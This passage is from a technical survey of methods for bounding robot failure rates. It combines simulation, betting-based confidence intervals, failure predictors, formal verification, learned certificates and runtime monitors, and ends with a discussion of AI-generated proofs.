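For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulated objects narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Achieving this with real objects alone would have taken about 80 of them instead of 60. Each object involved five physical runs, so the simulations saved around 100 runs. Based on the variances alone, the method could save almost half of the tests. The actual saving was smaller because an interval valid for small samples has to allow for more extreme results.

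In the last experiment, π₀ had an average score of 98.3 percent. Its few failures were unrelated to those in simulation, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. This is a serious limitation for safety guarantees, because a robot that is good enough to deploy rarely fails. A simulator can reduce the testing such a robot needs only if it predicts which runs will fail.

*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a similar result for a four-legged robot. Real and simulated errors in following a commanded speed had a correlation of 0.07 over 200 pairs. The method gave the simulator only as much weight as this correlation justified, so a poor simulator did little harm, but the variance fell by just 0.3 percent. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals from this type of method can miss the true value too often in small samples.

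Their experiments also depart from their theorem, which requires the real and simulated cases to come from the same distribution. The real tests used about 120 objects the team had collected, while the additional simulations used objects from a digital library. With four starting positions, π₀ averaged 0.820 in simulation on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. Part of that difference may be due to chance, but the full difference carries over into the estimate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for fine manipulation and builds its simulated copies with Gaussian splatting.

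### Using a simulator to place bets

A simulator can also help in a way that keeps the guarantee valid even if its predictions are useless. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, test each possible value m of the robot's average score with an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which each real result y multiplies by

1 + λ(y − m).

The gambler must choose the bet λ before seeing y. If m is the true average, the expected wealth never changes, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An engineer can therefore rule out every m for which the wealth has reached 1/α, and the remaining values form a confidence interval.

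Suppose y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, m is 0.1 and λ is 2. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each success by 0.8. Three failures in a row bring the wealth to almost 22, which rules out a failure rate of 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. The engineer may check the wealth after every run and stop at any time.

Chen and Weng use simulators to choose λ. Accurate predictions make the wealth grow faster for wrong values of m, which narrows the interval. The interval stays valid if the predictions are poor, but it is wider. The real runs must still be independent draws from one distribution, so the interval is not guaranteed to hold if the setting later changes. The method's published examples use synthetic data.

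### Predicting failures during a run

A robot could also avoid some failures by recognising them in advance. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) train a second network that watches the camera images and warns when the policy is about to fail. The policy can be a black box. A run counts as an error if the policy fails without a warning or if the network warns during a run that would have succeeded. Each environment thus gives one result, error or no error, and a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the error rate in new environments.

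When failures are rare, a network can have a low overall error rate and still miss every failure. If the policy fails in 1 percent of runs, a network that never gives a warning has an error rate of only 1 percent. The team therefore also bounds the false-negative rate, which is the share of failures that the network misses, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Engineers can give missed failures more weight in training, but this leads to more false alarms.

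The first experiment used a drone that chose its flight path from a depth image. The network received 20 images a second and had to warn of a crash half a second ahead, because the drone needs that long to stop. In the harder setting, the team placed extra obstacles where the drone could not see them from its starting point. In the second experiment, an arm with a camera on its wrist picked up one of three mugs, using policies at three levels of quality. The bounds came from 10,000 simulated environments for the drone and 5,000 for the arm. The prior used another 10,000 and 5,000, respectively.

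| Task | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on prediction errors | Errors in simulation | Errors in physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

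The predictor predicted all 11 crashes that would have happened in the drone trials, but it missed one failure with each of the two weaker mug policies. For the middle policy, the physical error rate of 13.3 percent was slightly above the bound, but one fewer error would have put it below. As in the earlier drone flights, the depth images were artificial, so these trials did not test the predictor on real depth-camera images.

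The error bound can also limit how often the drone crashes, provided that every warning comes early enough and stopping is safe. With random obstacles, the drone crashes without a warning in at most 12.8 percent of environments, compared with 25.3 percent for the policy alone.

Bounding the false-negative rate takes a very large amount of data when failures are rare, because the penalty in the formula is divided by the policy's failure rate. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, reducing that penalty to 10 percentage points would take almost 800 million environments with δ = 0.01, even if the KL term were zero. Testing a finished predictor takes much less data. If it catches all of 44 independent failures, it misses at most 10 percent of failures with 99 percent confidence, and collecting those 44 failures would take about 44,000 runs. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that policies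 with success rates such as 99.9 percent may need a large number of samples.

The predictor's bounds also assume that new environments come from the same distribution as its training data. A change in lighting could therefore make the policy fail and prevent the predictor from detecting the failure.

### Which assumptions a robot can check

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by computers). In their account, a property that holds for the model also holds for the real system if the assumptions hold for the real system. They give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption because data from the robot's use could prove it false.

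The study sorts assumptions into 14 types by what they describe. Its definitions also allow a rough division by whether a robot can check the assumptions while it works, though the study does not make this division itself.

| Assumption | Can the robot check it during operation? |
|---|---|
| Computing deadlines, limits on motors, late or missing sensor readings | Yes, from its own logs |
| Starting and operating region | Yes, if a reliable sensor measures the state |
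| Physical dynamics, accuracy of the motion model, size of disturbances | Partly, by comparing predicted and actual motion |
| Behaviour of people and other agents, faults and attacks | Partly, when a violation is visible |
| Accuracy of perception | Only with a separate measurement of the true value |
| No distribution shift | Only statistically, over many cases |
| Network structure and sensitivity, mathematical abstraction, simulators and other tools | Mostly no; engineers have to check these beforehand |

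The checks in the first row can be exact. One proof in the survey requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which a robot can verify by counting. Most other checks can reveal a violation but cannot confirm that an assumption holds. For example, a motion model that has correctly predicted every movement on dry floors may still be wrong on wet floors.

Perception is harder to check because a robot that misjudges its distance from a wall usually has no better estimate to compare with. A laser sensor can supply one, unless the wall is made of glass. Researchers also write little about perception. Sensing and perception together accounted for only 8.5 percent of the labels Li and colleagues gave to assumptions, compared with 53.8 percent for modelling. They recommend that researchers state the sensor noise, delays and detection rates that each guarantee requires, and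 show how the guarantee changes as those conditions worsen. Engineers could then program a robot to slow down or stop when its measured delay or noise exceeds the stated limit.

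## Joining proofs to statistical bounds

Combining a proof with a statistical bound could guarantee a robot's behavior where a good model exists and provide a measured failure rate everywhere else. The combined claim holds only if each way the robot can fail is covered by either the proof or the sample.

### Proving part of a test unnecessary

If a verifier has proved that a network makes no errors in some region of its inputs, random tests only need to cover the rest. Walker and Lomuscio (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*.

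Let p be the probability that a new case falls in the verified region, R the network's true error rate and R̂ its error rate on m independent test cases. The network must be fixed before the test, and the choice of region must not depend on the test cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ½ ln( [1 − p + √((1 − p)² + 4pd)] / (2d) ) ), where d = δ^(1/m).

If p is 0, the margin added to R̂ is the standard √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 test cases at 99 percent confidence. For small margins, the whole formula is very close to

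√( ln(1/δ) / (2m(1 + p)) ).

The proof therefore divides the margin by √(1 + p), which is at most about 1.41. With 90 percent of the probability verified (p = 0.9), the margin falls only from 4.8 to 3.5 points.

Engineers can get a much tighter bound from the same proof by testing only outside the region. The overall error rate is 1 − p times the error rate outside, so the margin shrinks by the same factor. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 test cases at 99 percent confidence.

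| Share of probability verified | Margin from the theorem | Margin if all 1,000 cases lie outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 50 percent | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 90 percent | 3.5 points | 0.48 points |
| 99 percent | 3.4 points | 0.048 points |

However, finding 1,000 cases outside a region that holds 90 percent of the probability takes about 10,000 draws. That is easy in a simulator, but with real buildings somebody has to find all 10,000, even though the proof removes the need to run the robot in 9,000 of them. If the robot never fails, the binomial bound on its failure rate is 0.046 percent, whether it ran in all 10,000 buildings or the proof covered 9,000 and it ran only in the rest.

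The theorem is also unnecessary when a network makes no errors in testing. If it makes none on 1,000 ordinary test cases, the binomial bound is 0.46 percent without any proof. Knowing where errors cannot occur does not improve this bound, because the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − c)^1000, depends only on the overall error rate c. Much of the theorem's gain comes from starting with a loose formula.

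The paper concludes that a region needs a probability of around 0.1 to make a significant difference. In its example, with 100 test cases, an observed error rate of 5 percent and δ = 0.05, a region with probability 0.21 halves δ. The paper also lists this region as halving the bound, but by its own formula the margin falls by only about 11 percent, from 12.2 to 10.9 percentage points.

The theorem's proof also mistakenly treats a test case inside the region as adding nothing to the total gap between true and observed error, when each such case adds R. As a result, the theorem can fail for very small δ. Suppose the region has probability one half, the network is wrong everywhere outside it, and δ is one in a million. With 1,000 test cases, the margin is 6.8 points, and the true error rate exceeds the bound in about one sample in 100,000, ten times as often as the theorem allows. The 3.5-point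 figure is still valid, because the network is correct on at least 90 percent of cases, and a standard tail bound puts the chance of exceeding the margin below 0.1 percent.

### Why verified images carry so little probability

Verifiers usually prove properties over small boxes around individual photographs, but a new camera image has almost no chance of falling inside one. Suppose noise gives each of an image's 3,072 values an independent 68 percent chance of staying within one brightness level of its noise-free value. Even if the robot returned to exactly the same spot in the same light, the chance that all the values stayed within one level would be 0.68^3072, which is less than 10^-500. Using a million boxes around different photographs would barely raise the chance, and images from a new building would be much further from those photographs.

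Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating p from a separate sample by counting how many of its cases fall in the region. If 900 of 1,000 do, p is at least 87 percent with 99 percent confidence. For boxes around photographs, the count would almost certainly be zero. Walker and Lomuscio leave practical use of the theorem to future work.

Proofs over regions of physical states are more promising. Akinwande and colleagues' proofs for the greyscale braking problem cover 65 percent of the grid of starting distances and speeds. If starts were spread evenly over the grid, a start would have a 65 percent chance of being covered. But the proofs hold for a vehicle that receives generated images, so a joint guarantee also has to account for the real camera.

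### A composite bound for a camera surrogate

Let O(x) be the set of images that the verifier allowed for in state x, and let V be the set of starting states from which it proved the robot safe for T steps. A real run is safe if it starts in V and every camera image belongs to O(x), where x is the robot's state when the camera took the image. This follows from the same step-by-step argument as in Ma and colleagues' theorem.

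Every failure must therefore involve an image outside the allowed set or a start outside V, which gives

P(failure) ≤ P(at least one image in the run is outside O) + P(the start is outside V).

The proof links images to safety, and sampling gives the two probabilities. The joint claim follows if the equations of motion are correct. If they may be wrong, the bound needs a third term for runs in which the robot moves in a way the model does not allow.

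Engineers who choose where the robot starts can make the second term zero. Otherwise, they can estimate it from random starts, as Ma and colleagues did. If all 2,000 starts succeed, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the second term at 95 percent confidence, while the formula in their paper gives 3 percent.

The first term is harder to reduce because each building gives only one yes-or-no result, however many images the robot takes there. If no image leaves the allowed set in any of 1,000 independently drawn buildings, the first term is at most 0.46 percent with 99 percent confidence. Testing the robot directly in the same number of buildings without a failure would give the same binomial bound.

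The composite bound can never be lower than the bound from a direct test on the same runs. Every crash in those runs also counts as an exception, meaning an image outside the set or an unverified start, so there are never more crashes than exceptions. Suppose 1,000 buildings and 2,000 random starts produce no exceptions, and the engineer divides a δ of 1 percent equally between the two terms. The composite bound is 0.53 + 0.26 = 0.79 percent, while counting crashes in the same 1,000 buildings gives 0.46 percent.

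With the composite bound, engineers can redesign the controller, run the verifier again and keep the same coverage result, provided they check images from all over each building and not only along the robot's path. The first term then doesn't depend on the controller. A direct test, by contrast, needs new buildings after each redesign that responds to its results. A person could also collect the images by carrying the camera through the buildings, which avoids robot crashes during data collection. The coverage result holds only if nobody adjusts the surrogate to fit the buildings used for the check. Even then, images from sampled positions cannot show that every position is covered.

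### The need for a tolerance

As it stands, the first term is useless for a learned generator. Generators almost never reproduce a real image exactly, so the term is practically 1, and the bound does not rule out the robot failing every time.

The set O(x) therefore needs a tolerance ε, as in Katz and colleagues' recall measure. A smaller ε raises the first term because more real images fall outside the set, while a larger ε raises the second because the verifier proves fewer starting states safe.

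Conformal prediction can set ε for whole runs. For each calibration building, it uses the largest distance between a real image and the nearest generated one. With 99 buildings, setting ε to the 95th smallest of these distances limits the first term to 5 percent, on average over calibration sets. With current generators, this ε would probably be too large for a verifier to prove anything.

Comparing actions avoids the problem with pixels. During the proof, the verifier computes a range of possible actions for each state. Engineers can check whether the policy's action on the real image falls in that range, which involves one or two numbers and not thousands of pixels. The same argument as before gives

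P(failure) ≤ P(at least one action in the run is outside its range) + P(the start is outside V).

A strange image now counts as a failure only if it leads to an action outside the range the proof covers. But the check applies to only one controller and has to be repeated for the next. Conformal reachability works the same way, but uses a bound on perception error instead of a range of actions.

### Certificates learned from sampled runs

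Another combination lets the samples produce the proof's main ingredient. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural network as a certificate, a function of the state whose values show that a run is safe. Their safety certificate V has three conditions:

- V is at most 0 at every permitted start.
- V is above 0 at every unsafe state.
- V rises at each step by less than 1/T of the difference between its lowest unsafe value and its highest starting value.

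Suppose a run has 100 steps, and V is at most −1 at every starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state. If each step raises V by less than 0.02, V rises by less than 2 over the run, so it stays below 1 and the robot never reaches an unsafe state.

The first two conditions concern fixed sets of states, but the third depends on how the robot moves. Rickard and colleagues check the third only along N independently sampled runs, then bound the probability that a new run violates it.

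The bound depends on the compression set, a subset of the runs from which the training algorithm would have produced the same certificate. If 10 runs out of 1,000 are enough to determine the certificate, the other 990 act much like a test set. The algorithm builds the compression set as it trains. It mostly uses the runs already in the set to update the certificate, and it adds another only when that run violates the conditions more than they do and would change the certificate in a different direction.

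The table gives the resulting bounds for 1,000 runs at 99 percent confidence, calculated from the paper's equation.

| Runs in the compression set | Bound on the probability that a new run breaks the certificate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 13.9% |

A run that satisfies all the conditions is safe, so the same figures bound the rate of unsafe runs, which establishes the joint claim. The controller was fixed before the runs, so engineers can get a better bound more simply by counting how many of the 1,000 were unsafe. If none were, the failure rate is at most 0.46 percent. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that one can check the property directly, but respond that this provides no certificate. They hope to use certificates later to design controllers.

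The certificate takes the robot's state as its input, so it doesn't need a model of what images look like, and the sampled runs could come from a robot that steers by camera. But the unsafe states are the same in every run, so the walls must be in the same place each time. To cover new buildings, the certificate would need a description of each building as a further input, and every sampled run would have to come from a different building.

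*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a stricter procedure that also trains a certificate on samples, but then uses a solver to check the conditions for every state. If the certificate passes, the guarantee for the solver's model has no failure probability. However, the solver needs full knowledge of that model, which for a camera-guided robot includes the camera.

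### Checking a certificate while the robot moves

Verifying a certificate for every possible state can take too long, and a robot visits very few of those states. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) use a monitor that, at regular intervals, over-approximates the set of states reachable from the current state within a short time. The monitor verifies the certificate only in that region and issues a warning if the check fails.

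The robot keeps moving while the monitor computes. If the robot needs h seconds to stop safely, each check has to cover h seconds plus two intervals, because one interval passes during the computation and another passes before the next result arrives. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes within one interval, a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold for at least the next h seconds.

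The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every tenth of a second. A conventional verifier had reached no answer after two hours on one certificate, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. Out of 323 runs, the monitor found violations of the certificate in 5 when it checked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it checked 200 steps ahead. Checking further ahead covers more states, including many that the satellite may never visit, so a warning does not mean that the run would have ended badly.

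The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the theorem requires a limit on how long any check can take. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where many pieces of the network need verifying. They also warn that a robot already close to that edge may have no time to stop.

The only information the monitor needs about the controller is the limits on its commands, so the controller could be a camera policy with billions of weights. But the monitor also needs the robot's true state, a model of its motion and a description of the unsafe states. Indoors, that means another sensor to locate the robot and a map that shows every obstacle.

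With those in place, the monitor's theorem and a reliable way to stop cover collisions, while a statistical bound from sampled buildings can cover how often a warning interrupts the robot's task. If the sample were misleading, the robot would leave some journeys unfinished, but it would be no less safe.

### Verified movements and a learned choice between them

The robot's motion usually has known equations, but the images and obstacles do not. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) therefore use proofs for the motion and statistical bounds for the images and obstacles. They build on Veer and Majumdar's drone, whose network uses a depth image to choose among short flight paths computed in advance.

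For each path, a reachability tool computes a funnel, which is a set certain to contain the drone at every moment in any wind up to a stated strength. The drone can fly one path after another if the end of the first funnel lies inside the start of the second. It then stays within the joined funnels throughout the flight.

In training, a flight counts as successful only if the whole funnel misses every obstacle, so the funnel's cost is at least as high as the cost of any single flight inside it. A PAC-Bayes bound on the average funnel cost in new environments should therefore also bound the drone's average cost there, for any wind within the limit. This guarantee relies on the proof for the drone's motion in wind and on the sampled environments for the obstacles and images.

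The drone had seven paths, and each funnel took about five minutes to compute for a model with 12 state variables. The simulated courses contained 50 cylinders each. In a second test, a simulated car on a five-lane highway chose whether to keep its lane, move left or move right. It received the exact positions of the five nearest vehicles, so the test involved no images. Both bounds used 4,000 environments and hold with 99 percent confidence. They apply to the share of planned movements that the robot does not complete before a collision.

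| Robot | Bound on average cost | Cost without disturbances | Cost with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |
| Car, with funnels | 16.2% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Car, without funnels | 16.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% |

The car trained without funnels exceeded its bound once disturbances pushed it off course. Both robots trained with funnels stayed within theirs.

Even so, the joint claim does not quite follow. Wind can leave the drone in a slightly different place at the end of a path, so its camera takes a slightly different image. If the network's outputs for left and right were nearly tied, the new image can reverse its choice. The drone then enters a funnel that nobody checked against the obstacles in that environment.

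Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances can change which path is chosen. They argue that a good low-level controller keeps the drone near its planned path, so the images stay similar, and that the simulations support the guarantee. But even a tiny change in the image can change which path scores highest, and the new path may be completely different.

The published figures suggest that the wind did change some of the drone's choices. The bound of 19.7 percent implies an average funnel cost of between 16 and 17 percent in the 4,000 environments. If the wind never changed a choice and the drone never left its funnels, its cost in wind could not be higher than the funnel cost in the same environments. In the new environments, the drone's cost in wind was 19.0 percent. Sampling error could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The theorem does not allow for changed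 choices, but the bound still held, seemingly because its margin for an unlucky sample covered the extra cost.

Choosing the whole sequence of paths from the first image would repair the argument, but the drone would then fly most of the course without using its camera. Treating the wind as part of each sampled environment would also repair it, but the bound would then hold only for winds from the same distribution, rather than for every wind up to the limit. A third repair is to prove that the network makes the same choice for every image the drone could receive at the end of a funnel. This would preserve the original claim but require a camera model for each environment. A simulator has the geometry needed to build one, so the proof could probably cover simulated courses first.

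### When AI writes the proofs

Proving properties of software now takes far less human effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

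If AI made proofs easy to produce, it could remove several weaknesses in robot verification. It could prove that a network verifier's code handles rounding correctly and lacks the bugs that have led some tools to report false proofs. It could also write a statistical theorem in a form that a computer can check. A proof checker would have rejected the step in Walker and Lomuscio's argument that omits cases inside the verified region.

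No published standard defines what a camera will record in the next building, whereas a software proof can start from an exact description of the machine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the software guarantees apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled environment of Linux on a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is a published standard that defines what each processor instruction does.

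AI could write a detailed model of a lens, a lamp and a corridor, and prove a robot safe in it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what any such proof depends on, including its assumptions and "a correspondence between the formal artifact and the deployed system". A manufacturer can design a processor to match the standard, but nobody designs homes to match a camera model, so engineers have to measure how well the model fits by taking images in real buildings. For buildings that nobody has measured, they still have to rely on the first term of the composite bound, and lowering that term requires more independently sampled buildings, however easy the proofs become to produce.
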